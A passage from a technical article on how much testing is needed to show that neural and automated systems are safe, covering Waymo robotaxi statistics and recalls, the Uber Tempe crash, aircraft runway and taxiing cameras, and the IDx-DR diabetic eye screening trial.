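A car with a fifth of the human death rate would still have a 45% chance of failing the 275-million-mile test, which allows no deaths. As with Haralick's inspection machines, a longer test that allows some failures is fairer. Allowing up to two deaths in 578 million miles gives the same 95% confidence, and this car would pass 87% of the time.

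If driving is the only evidence of safety, a car that follows hand-written rules needs as many test miles as one that uses a neural network. Kalra and Paddock contrast driverless cars with curtain airbags, which engineers can test in a laboratory because they can define and recreate the relevant temperatures and impacts.

### Waymo's first 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo. About 50 million of those miles came in the last three months (Dow, 2026, *Waymo says it has stopped 841 injuries in 271 million autonomous miles*). At that pace, the fleet would have passed RAND's 275 million miles in early July.

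But those miles included a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another vehicle. RAND's benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so this one raises the distance needed to 435 million miles. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles, and Waymo accepts that it has driven too little for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes.

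There is far more evidence on injuries. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number that Waymo's published figures imply human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

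Three crashes is a small count, but if the benchmark is right, the true reduction in serious crashes is at least about 85%, with 95% confidence. Injury crashes at junctions fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%.

Almost all the uncertainty in comparing driverless cars with human drivers comes from the group with fewer miles, so it is misleading for Dow to infer a gap in the data from the 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. Waymo calculates that once the human benchmark covers more than about 100 million miles, adding more human driving hardly changes the result. The benchmark's accuracy matters more than its size. People fail to report many crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes.

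The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison of Waymo's robotaxis and human drivers, using data from 2021 to 2024. It counted the robotaxi crashes that its researchers judged an ordinary person would have reported to the police. According to its report, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

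In January 2026, Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was still open. It remains open for deaths, but the evidence on injuries in Waymo's cities is now strong, although the software has kept changing. Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agrees with RAND's conclusion but points out that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Waymo's figures pool many software versions, and a version in service for three months at the 2026 pace would cover only about 50 million miles, too few to meet RAND's standard.

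### Many failure modes, each very rare

Developers also drive test miles to find failures and fix them. How much this helps depends on how many failure modes share the risk.

Suppose a vision system has 1,000 failure modes, each of which causes an error in 1 image in a million. The total error rate is 1 in 1,000. In 100,000 random tests, the chance that a given mode appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

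The tests therefore produce about 100 errors and reveal about 95 of the 1,000 modes. Even if engineers fix all 95 perfectly, the error rate falls by only 9.5%. If the same total risk came from ten modes, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, every mode would appear about ten times, and engineers could almost certainly find and fix them all.

Koopman (2018), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the same comparison for cars. He imagined two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles and each drive a billion test miles.

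| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing those seen | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million miles |

A distribution has a heavy tail when very rare events together make up much of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that such a tail could defeat any plan to drive, wait for failures and fix them.

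Many rare situations are combinations of ordinary things. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go, but if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. Every object in the scene is common in training images, so a checklist of objects would not reveal the problem. Koopman's team also found that one perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training images included no rain or roadworks.

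More training examples give diminishing returns here too. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, analysed a simplified model of learning from heavy-tailed data and suspects that deep networks would improve even more slowly than the model.

### The chance that the next failure is new

Engineers do not know how many failure modes remain, but they can estimate the total risk from those they have not seen. The method comes from Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is

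chance that the next test reveals a new failure mode ≈ (number of modes seen exactly once) / (number of tests)

This is because a mode with probability p has a chance np(1 − p)^(n−1) of appearing exactly once in n tests. Dividing by n leaves p(1 − p)^(n−1), the chance that the mode does not appear in n − 1 tests and then appears in the next. Adding these chances over all modes gives the chance that the next test reveals a new one.

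In the example with 1,000 modes, about 90 of the 95 discovered modes appear exactly once. The estimate is therefore 90 in 100,000, or 0.09%, which matches the true risk from the 905 undiscovered modes. Since there were about 100 errors, the next error has about a 90% chance of being a new kind. In Koopman's second case, about 990 kinds appear exactly once in a billion miles, so the estimate is one new surprise every 1.01 million miles, the same as his figure.

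Like the rule of three, the calculation needs a representative sample and a fixed system. It also depends on how engineers sort failures into modes. If they group all school bus incidents together, they see one mode many times, but if they separate the incidents by junction type and stop-arm position, they may see several modes once each. Broad groups lower the estimate, but they are justified only if one fix works for the whole group.

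### The Uber crash in Tempe

A driverless car's software does two main jobs. Perception works out what is around the car and how it is moving, and planning decides what the car should do. A test set of labelled images tests only perception.

Both jobs went wrong on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This was the first fatal crash of a prototype designed to drive itself without supervision, according to Mcity (2019), a research centre at the University of Michigan. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

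| Time before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The label changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised that a bicycle was in the car's path and a crash was likely |
| 0.2 seconds | The car sounded an alert and began to slow down |

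The changing labels were a perception error, but other design decisions made it far more dangerous. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions when predicting its path, so its predictions did not reflect Herzberg's steady movement across the road. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The car waited one second before reacting because of a planning rule. Uber's engineers had added the delay because the software often raised false alarms about hazards, and they relied on the human operator to act in the meantime. The operator was looking at a phone, which the NTSB gave as the immediate cause of the crash.

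The car was travelling at 44 mph and was about 110 metres away when the radar detected Herzberg. Gentle braking from that point would have stopped it in time. Hard braking as late as 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the collision speed from 39 mph to under 20 mph.

More images of people with bicycles might have made the labels steadier. But engineers could have found the other faults without any images by asking, as in a HAZOP study, what would happen if a label changed or if someone crossed in the wrong place. The crash is therefore weak evidence that neural networks need more test data, although the delay was there because perception was unreliable.

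### Waymo's recalls

Waymo has recalled its software several times since 2024. In these recalls, the company updates the software and the cars stay in its fleet.

The February 2024 recall followed two collisions in Phoenix. A tow truck was pulling a pickup at an angle, and a Waymo car wrongly predicted where the pickup would go and hit it. A few minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars had detected the pickup but failed to predict its motion correctly, a step between perception and planning. The second collision also shows that failures within a fleet are not independent, because the cars share the same software and the same unusual truck can cause all of them to fail.

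In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole at low speed in a Phoenix alley. Its software had scored the damage from hitting the pole too low, and its map lacked the hard edge of the road. Waymo corrected both. The car had detected the pole, so this was mainly a planning error.

The May 2025 recall concerned gates, chains and similar barriers, which Waymo cars had hit at least 16 times between 2022 and 2024. Either kind of error could cause such collisions. A thin chain may reflect too little laser light for the software to detect it, or the planner may treat a detected gate as something the car can drive through.

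The school-bus recall of December 2025 has a clearer cause. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again before the lights stopped flashing or the stop arm retracted. Since the cars had detected a reason to stop, the fault was probably in planning, although the software may also have misread the signals after the car stopped. Testing the software on photographs of buses could not have revealed that the cars moved off too early.

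*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the fault lasted from the 20 August 2025 software release until the 5 November release. If the August release introduced it, the millions of miles driven earlier could not have revealed it.

Fixing the fault was also harder than assumed in Koopman's arithmetic. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 incidents. Five came after a letter from Waymo about software updates, according to the district's lawyer, quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents, including one on 12 January 2026, a month after the recall. Koopman cites reports that the district had tried without success to help Waymo train its cars to stop for buses.

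When announcing the recall, Waymo's safety chief, quoted by Engadget, pointed out that its cars have far fewer crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do. But crash statistics don't include cars that pass a stopped school bus without hitting a child. To find out how often this happens, engineers have to count the cars' encounters with stopped buses.

### Two sensor channels

Developers may be able to test a car's parts even if they can't drive enough miles to test the whole car. Mobileye has argued for two separate perception channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and laser scanners. Each builds its own model of the surroundings, so the car is in danger only if both miss the same hazard.

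Suppose each channel makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours. If the errors are independent, both fail in the same hour with a probability of

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

By the rule of three, it would take 300 million hours without a joint failure to show directly that such failures happen at most once per 100 million hours. It takes only 30,000 hours to show that each channel meets its own target, and both channels can be tested on the same drives.

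This saving holds only if the two channels fail independently. If the laser channel also fails in 1% of the hours in which the camera channel fails, both fail together in 1 in a million hours, a hundred times more often than if they were independent. To confirm that the laser channel fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those hours, testers need about 30,000 hours in which the camera channel failed. Collecting those takes 300 million hours of driving, as many as the direct test. Two channels can make a car much safer, but testers cannot confirm the full benefit any faster through driving alone.

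There are good reasons to expect failures to coincide. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had students independently write 27 programs from the same specification and ran them on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than if their failures had been independent, partly because some cases were harder for everyone. Zendel's laser study found that sensors shared a weakness in fog and spray but hardly any in glare, so engineers can concentrate their tests for joint failures on fog and spray.

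Both channels also feed the same planner. If the planner makes the car pull away from a school bus too early, a second view of the bus will not help.

Robotaxi companies use people as another backup. When the software has low confidence, for example about the colour of a traffic light, it requests help from a remote assistant. Koopman considers this essential for general use but points out that the software has to detect when it needs help, and learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant then needs enough time to understand the scene, and may still give the wrong answer.

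### Simulating dangerous events more often

Most miles are uneventful and reveal little. In a simulator, engineers can make dangerous events more frequent and then correct for this in the result. Statisticians call the method importance sampling. If a scenario x has probability P(x) on real roads and Q(x) in the simulator, each crash in that scenario counts as

P(x) / Q(x)

crashes. Adding up these weights and dividing by the number of simulated scenarios gives an estimate of the real crash rate.

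Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close once every 100,000 miles, and the driverless car crashes in 1% of these cases. That is one crash in 10 million miles, so ordinary simulation would need a billion miles to produce 100 crashes. If the simulator produces a close cut-in every 10 miles, 100 crashes take only 100,000 miles. Because cut-ins are then 10,000 times as frequent as on the road, each crash counts as 1/10,000 of a crash, and the estimated rate is still one in 10 million miles.

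Mcity made accelerated evaluation one of the three parts of its proposed test for driverless cars, alongside ordinary driving skills and unusually hard situations. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues, also at Michigan, trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves when they were most likely to cause a crash. To make the training manageable, they removed the long uneventful stretches from the training data. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks while its software reacted to the simulated traffic. The method measured crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. At that rate, a test of 275 million miles would take between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

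This makes simulation the most powerful of the three ways to save miles, but its estimate is only as accurate as P(x). If close cut-ins really happen every 20,000 miles, the estimate in the example is five times too low. If the simulator contains no school buses, they add nothing to the estimated risk, however many miles it runs. Simulated traffic is also better suited to testing planning than perception, because a network may react differently to simulated images than to real ones.

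*Efficient Black box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* warns that testing each new software version on a fixed set of scenarios leads to overfitting and false confidence. The scenarios have to change as the failure modes change, so engineers need to search for dangerous events again after each update.

### Searching for unknown hazards

The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a working camera that misreads glare. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers test the known hazards and reduce their risk, for example by improving the software or restricting where the car can drive. They also search for unknown hazards, through methods such as long road tests and randomised simulation, and add any they find to the known ones. The search can stop once there is enough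 evidence that the remaining risk meets a target set in advance.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a related document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, extends the safety work to training and test data and to monitoring the system after release.

Good–Turing gives one way to judge how close the search for new kinds of failure is to finished. If a new kind still turns up every million miles, the developers have not finished, even if they have fixed every failure so far. In Koopman's case with 100,000 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of searching would barely change the rate at which new kinds turn up. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticise industry standards for concentrating on specifically identified hazards, when a driverless car has to operate in an open world.

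Developers can still limit the conditions a car must handle. Waymo's cities had no significant snow in the period to March 2026, and its published comparison leaves out motorways because it had driven few miles on them. A car that never drives in snow needs no tests in snow, just as a bottling-line camera under a regulated lamp needs no tests in other lighting. But the 271 million miles provide no evidence about snow, so Waymo will need new evidence before it can claim the same safety record in a city with hard winters.

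## Aircraft cameras for landing and taxiing

Regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years, with no changes to the software. RAND's 275 million miles for driverless cars would take only 11 million hours at 25 mph.

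### Why testing cannot reach the target

The difficulty of measuring very high reliability by testing predates neural networks in aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a program that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A program that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing ten copies at once would reduce the wait to 114,000 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten.

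Finding and fixing bugs does not achieve the target failure rate either. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers fixed the first bug, and on 0.08% after they fixed the sixth. A flight-control computer handles about ten inputs a second, so to meet the target, it can fail on only about 3 in 10^15 inputs. If the failure rate kept falling at the same pace, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would cause a failure only about once in 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected relying on several separately written programs, because nobody could test whether they fail independently.

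Neither conventional nor neural vision systems could pass a test of 3 billion hours, so aviation regulators accept other evidence for conventional software. Under the standard DO-178C, developers trace the code to written requirements, and reviewers check the code against those requirements. Nobody can check a neural network's weights in this way, so neural systems have no established substitute for the test.

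### Operating limits for a runway camera

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean looked for a way to adapt conventional development to neural networks in two joint projects between 2019 and 2021. The first project used a landing guidance system as its example and the second a system that detects other aircraft, according to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024). Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements leading down to the code and tests leading back up. The projects turned the V into a W by adding steps for collecting data, training the network and checking it on images that its developers have not used.

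*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) applied this process to Daedalean's landing system in a project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A camera under the wing takes six pictures a second. One neural network finds the runway, and another reduces it to six numbers, including the angle between its edges. Classical software then calculates the aircraft's position from these numbers and the runway's known width, and smooths the result over time.

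The developers wrote down operating bounds for the system and compared their images with them.

| Condition | Operating limit | Gap in the images |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to runway | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles | Few close to the runway with the camera at a large angle to it |
| Angle of approach | 2.5 to 8 degrees | Few both steep and far to one side |
| Sun | At least 5 degrees above the horizon | Few with the sun above 70 degrees |
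| Weather | Visibility of at least 4 km | Too few in poor weather |
| Runway | Hard surface, visible markings | None wider than 50 m, too few in deserts |

Under the process, the data should be representative and also complete, meaning that they cover all the operating conditions. A representative sample contains very few steep approaches from one side, so engineers need extra images to measure errors there. Developers should not be able to see the test set, and ideally a different team should build it.

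Daedalean collected over 200,000 real images at 14 airports and added 30,000 synthetic ones. Labelling each real image by hand took about 20 seconds, or more than 1,100 hours in total. Daedalean had little existing material to draw on. *LARD* (2023), a later runway dataset, reports finding no earlier image collection that shows runways from the front and from the air.

To measure coverage, Balduzzi and colleagues divided the range of each position measurement into ten steps, which made 1,000 combinations. About 700 contained at least one image, and most of the empty ones were dangerous to fly. But one image per combination, like one image per hazard in CV-HAZOP, is almost useless for estimating the error rate. Showing that the error rate is at most 1 in 100 in every combination would take about 300,000 test images, even without varying the weather, season or runway. The images would also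 have to be independent, but a typical 90-second approach produces 540 pictures of the same runway in the same light.

The project never collected a test set, partly because of the cost. Its developers instead measured errors on validation images, which they had kept out of training but used to compare versions of the network.

### What a generalisation bound can prove

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a network can do on new images than on the images used to measure it. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

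error rate on new images ≤ measured error rate + ε

The simplest case is a finished network and n independent test images. By a result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the number of test images, n, is about 15,000. The rule of three needs only 300 images to put an upper limit of 1% on the error rate, but it applies only when the test finds no errors. The formula for n does not include the number of weights in the network.

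Developers would like to get a guarantee from the training images alone and save the cost of a test set. But training selects a network because it does well on those images. The bound must therefore hold for every network that training could have selected. If there are M of them, the chance that at least one looks better than it is by more than ε can be up to M times as large, so

n = [ln(M) + ln(1/δ)] / (2ε²)

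An engineer who uses example images to choose the best of 256 possible thresholds for the bottle-cap check needs about 43,000 images. A small neural network might have a million weights, each stored as 32 bits, which makes 2^32,000,000 possible networks and raises the number of images needed to 111 billion. With 200,000 images, the bound guarantees nothing, because it allows the true error rate to be up to 745 percentage points above the measured one and no error rate can exceed 100%.

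Better-known bounds replace M with a measure of how flexible the network is, but Balduzzi and colleagues found that these usually fail in the same way with large networks. Newer bounds use other properties, such as how far engineers can compress a network without harming it. One of these guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5% on ImageNet for a network that scored 65%. *Confidence Dimension for Deep Learning based on Hoeffding Inequality and Relative Evaluation* (2022) points out that some bounds get worse with more training images while the measured error falls.

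A useless bound is not evidence that the network is bad, because the bound covers every network that training could have produced, including those that only memorise their training images. Real networks usually do much better than the bound, but a developer who needs a guarantee has to get it from separate test images.

Balduzzi and colleagues took this route and worked through an example with an imagined test set of a million images, on which the network made the same errors as on the validation images. They expressed each error as a multiple of the uncertainty that the network itself had reported. If these errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the true average lies within

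5.8 × σ / √n

of the measured one. The factor 5.8 comes from allowing only a 1 in 10 million chance that any of the limits in the example is wrong. With a cautious value of 5 for σ, the margin is 0.029. For one of the six numbers, the measured average was 0.284, so the true average would lie between 0.255 and 0.313. Collecting the million images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and labelling them would occupy 20 people for about six weeks.

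This is practical, but it falls far short of demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours. The 1 in 10 million figure is the chance that the limits are wrong, not the chance of a bad landing. The limits apply to the average and spread of the errors, but a crash would more likely come from a rare, very large error. The measurements departed most from a bell curve among the largest errors.

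The calculation also treats the images as independent, although a million images come from only about 1,850 approaches. If errors within an approach had a correlation of 0.05, the effective number of images would be about 36,000 and the margin would grow to 0.15. The example also excludes one runway because the network's errors there were consistently biased, probably for lack of training images. The bound therefore does not apply to landings on that runway.

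### Test flights in Florida

In March 2021, Daedalean demonstrated the system to the FAA on two flights with 18 approaches. Even if all 18 had been perfect, the true failure rate could have been as high as 15%. The flights were more useful for finding failures than for measuring how often they occur.

Some of these problems had causes that engineers could analyse without more images. The system briefly lost the runway during sharp turns because its computer could search the whole picture only once every 1.4 seconds. On another approach, it underestimated the distance because the runway database contained a slightly wrong width. The calculated distance is proportional to the width, so a width 8% too small makes the distance 8% too short.

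The networks' own mistakes were harder to foresee. At a runway that was not in the training images, the system failed on two of four approaches because it also detected other runways, including a parallel one that came into view first. It flagged its estimates as too uncertain and gave no guidance. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which looked like a runway with its two ends. An engineer could now add rivers with bridges to the test images, but would probably not have thought of them beforehand.

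### Searching for failures in a simulator

Aircraft makers can test many more conditions in a simulator than in the air. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) describes a search for failures in TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and direction from a camera on the right wing, and a handwritten controller steers the aircraft.

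The researchers used the flight simulator X-Plane to vary the time of day, cloud type, amount of rain, distance along the runway, distance from the centreline and direction of the aircraft. Each run lasted 30 seconds. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline and had to get within 1.5 m of it in ten seconds and stay there. TaxiNet managed this in only 55% of more than 4,000 random runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9%.

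Plotting the results against each condition revealed several failure modes. TaxiNet consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off about 1,450 m along the runway, where another runway crosses and interrupts the markings. The effect of clouds depended on the time of day. TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky at 8 am, but better under the clouds at 2 pm. Testing only in the darkest weather would therefore have missed the afternoon failures.

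Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow fainter. To test whether the shadow was causing the erratic afternoon results, they switched off shadows in the simulator, and the erratic results disappeared. Fewer tests are needed once the cause is known, because an engineer can calculate from the sun's position when a shadow will be in view at any airport and concentrate the tests on those times.

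To find out which part of the system was at fault, the researchers also repeated the failed runs, giving the controller the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate. The controller met the requirement every time, so all the failures came from the network.

They then retrained the network on new simulated images, using the same number as Boeing had used for the original.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
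|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The gains came from better coverage, since the number of images stayed the same. Retraining on images spread evenly across conditions removed the dependence on time of day and clouds but not the failure at the crossing. The extra images of the crossing helped there, although the aircraft still typically strayed by several metres. They also made results worse along the rest of the runway.

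In another experiment, the researchers took the network trained on random conditions and trained it further with 20% more images. Its success rate rose from 82% to 85% when the added images were random. It fell to 73% when they all showed the crossing, which shows that fixing one failure mode can create others.

Fremont and colleagues stressed that TaxiNet was a simple prototype and that a 14% failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system. The 14% does not estimate how often TaxiNet would fail in use, because the simulations did not reproduce conditions in their real proportions.

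Four thousand runs were enough to find these failures because they were common. Dividing each of the five continuous conditions into ten steps and including the six types of cloud gives 600,000 combinations. A fault confined to one combination would have had less than a 1% chance of appearing in the 4,000 runs.

The search also covers only what the simulator can vary and draw. Nobody had listed shadows as a condition, but X-Plane drew them, so the search could find them. X-Plane apparently drew no rain at settings below about 25%, so the search could not test drizzle. The six conditions did not include snow, a dirty lens or a different airport.

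More computing power would not remove this limit. If a landing system runs for 90 seconds in each hour of flight, three billion approaches would take 75 million hours of operation. A thousand simulators running at ten times normal speed could finish them in about ten months. As with accelerated road simulation, the quality of the results would still depend on how accurately the simulation represents real conditions.

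Engineers can also analyse the classical parts of such a system separately. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses a simplified model of TaxiNet's controller and the aircraft's movement to derive the conditions that the network's estimates must meet to keep the aircraft safe. These conditions identify which errors could endanger the aircraft, but engineers must still test the network to find out how often it makes them.

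### The rules in 2025 and 2026

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal for rules on AI (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025) and opened it for three months of consultation (AINonline, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025). EASA made the proposal because it must apply the European Union's AI Act to aviation. The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, but not the most autonomous systems. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would add this general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*).

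According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the proposal builds on the agency's earlier guidance for machine learning. Like the work with Daedalean, that guidance calls for developers to define the operating conditions and show that their data are complete and representative, but it does not prescribe a number of test images. Balduzzi and colleagues expected the number to depend on the complexity of the network and the guarantee the developer wants. A report from an EASA-backed research project concludes that finding practicable ways to comply will take further research.

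The FAA has moved more cautiously. Its report with Daedalean does not count as policy, and its 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out principles without specifying test sizes. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have a joint committee of more than 500 members writing ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft. The committee had expected to publish a standard by the end of 2022 but was still working on this one in 2025.

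For now, developers can reduce the evidence they need by limiting what the system does. In Balduzzi and colleagues' safety analysis, undetected wrong guidance is catastrophic if the system lands the aircraft by itself, and the guidance function has to meet Level A, the strictest level of development assurance. If the system only advises a pilot who can see the runway, the same function has to meet Level C. An independent monitor that compares the guidance with data from other sensors could also reduce the danger in an autonomous aircraft, as long as it doesn't fail in the same conditions as the camera.

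## Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness. Treatment works best when doctors find it early, yet fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, is a neural system that analyses photographs of the retina in an ordinary doctor's office and decides whether the patient needs to see a specialist. It reached the market after a trial with 900 patients, whereas testing alone could never prove an airliner's landing system safe enough. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it as the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician checking the images.

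### The trial

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) recruited people with diabetes but no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices. After four hours of training, staff who had never photographed an eye took four pictures of each patient. For the reference diagnosis, certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures with a second camera and scanned the thickness of the retina. Three expert readers graded these photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's answers. A patient counted as diseased if either eye had macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina) or retinopathy that was more than mild.

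Of the 900 patients, 819 had both an expert grading and an output from the software. The results include sensitivity, the fraction of diseased patients the test detects, and specificity, the fraction of other patients it clears.

| Group | Patients | Correct answers | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased (sensitivity) | 198 | 173 | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Not diseased (specificity) | 621 | 556 | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |
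| Sight-threatening disease | 38 | 37 | 97.4% | 86.2–99.9% |
| Swelling at the centre, found by scan | 19 | 16 | 84.2% | 60.4–96.6% |

(The first two rates come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from the simple fractions.)

Only diseased patients provide evidence about sensitivity. If s is the sensitivity and D the number of diseased patients, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/D)

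With 198 diseased patients, the margin of error on the share of cases a system detects is 4.6 percentage points. Adding 10,000 healthy patients would not change this margin, because the share is measured only on patients with the disease. Halving the margin would take about 800 diseased patients, or about 3,300 participants if about a quarter of them have the disease. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), a study in Liberia, included only about 11 patients with disease serious enough to refer. Even a system that caught all 11 could be missing 24% of such patients.

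Partway through the trial, Abràmoff and colleagues began recruiting people with high blood sugar to find enough patients with the disease. About 32% of these recruits had it, compared with 19% of the others. They corrected the specificity for this change but not the sensitivity. The sensitivity may be slightly too high if the extra patients had more severe disease, which is easier to see.

The required number of diseased patients came from a calculation much like the one for a factory's buyer and seller. A system with a sensitivity of only p₀ = 75% should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing, and one with p₁ = 85% should have at least an 85% chance. This gives

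D = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.04√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]² ≈ 149

The trial therefore had enough patients to rule out a sensitivity of 75%. It did not prove a sensitivity above 85%, because the interval extends down to 81.8%, although the paper describes 85% as an endpoint the system exceeded.

IDx, which makes the software, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff has been the company's chief executive. To limit IDx's influence, one contractor managed the study, and another locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end.

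### Why a trial of this size could be enough

The IDx-DR trial could be small mainly because regulators could tolerate many errors. The system missed about one in eight patients with the disease. If the FDA had required a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, the trial would have needed about 12,400 participants, including about 3,000 with the disease, and the system could not have missed any of them.

A patient whom IDx-DR misses may also be caught at a later screening. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months. The second screening helps only if the software doesn't repeat its mistake, but the disease usually becomes easier to see as it gets worse. IDx-DR caught all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease, though a sample that small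 is still compatible with missing 17% of such patients. The alternative, direct examination by eye doctors, also missed patients in earlier studies, with average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale.

The clearance summarised by Innolitics was also narrow, covering only adults without a previous diagnosis of retinopathy and only one camera, the Topcon NW400. Before making a diagnosis, the software checks focus, exposure, colour and whether the picture shows the right area. Staff in the trial had three attempts to take pictures that the software would accept. If all three failed, they widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and had three more. With these steps, the software gave a result for 96.1% of patients with an expert grading.

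Finally, the researchers recruited patients at ordinary practices instead of selecting pictures from an archive. An almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the trial's lower sensitivity partly to less skilled photographers, a stricter reference standard and a less selective sample.

The trial was too small to estimate sensitivity precisely for particular groups. The analysis found no significant effect of race or site on sensitivity, but it included only 12 Asian patients. With about 20 diseased patients per site, the margin of error for sensitivity at one site would be about 15 percentage points.

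### Lesion detectors and whole-image networks

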